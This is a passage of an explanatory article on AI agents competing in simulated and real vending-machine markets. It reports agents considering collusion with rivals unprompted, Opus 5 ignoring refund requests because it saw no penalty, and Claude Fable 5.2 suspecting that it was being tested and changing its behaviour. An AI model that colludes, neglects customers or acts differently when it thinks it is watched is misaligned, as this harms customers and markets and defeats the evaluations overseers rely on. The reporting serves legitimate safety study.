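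The other two prompts have a similar problem, because they assign the agents a cooperative or competitive role but give them nothing to gain or lose. The cooperative agents had no actual puzzle. In one conversation, they described pieces of an imaginary jigsaw to each other and announced that they had found every one. In a competitive conversation, two agents took turns offering each other "a great deal" without mentioning a product or a price. In the vending arena, the agents made real choices that affected their score, so they could depart from their assigned role.

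### From simulated markets to real ones

The arena shows that AI agents can think of colluding without a human suggesting it. The agents could email their rivals, and their instructions mentioned only profit. Testing one agent at a time could never reveal this. Days before the July results, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

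A handful of games between three or four models can't show how often deployed agents would collude. Agents' behaviour also depends heavily on their instructions. An agent judged solely on its bank balance has no reason to care about a fine, a lawsuit or its owner's reputation unless these reduce the balance. Opus 5 ignored refund requests partly because it saw no penalty. Agents that answer to real customers and courts may behave better, but a company recreates the conditions of the arena if it gives its agent a sales target and never checks how the agent meets it.

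Agents may also realise that the market isn't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was being tested when it ran a vending machine alone. It remembered a paper about the benchmark, including that each product had a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and took customers' complaints for test questions. It ordered in small quantities and paid about 40% more than it might have for the same goods. It ended the year in 12th place with $9,628, while the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, made $16,484. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result.

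Such suspicion could make an agent behave better or worse in a simulation than it would in a real market. It may turn down a cartel it would otherwise join because it thinks an examiner is watching, or refuse refunds it would pay to real people because it thinks its customers are imaginary.

Real shops produce problems that a simulation can miss. In one trial with no rival business, an AI agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices while a second agent acted as chief executive. According to Futurism, the kiosk agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

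According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had put seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms by that month. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people could help with physical work such as refilling. But machines in different companies' offices hardly compete for customers, so they offer little opportunity for a price war or a cartel. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Petersson (2026) describes how records from agents that run real shops and cafés can be turned into repeatable tests. Records from two rival shops on the same street would be especially useful, because they would show what agents do when the customers, the money and the competitor are all real.
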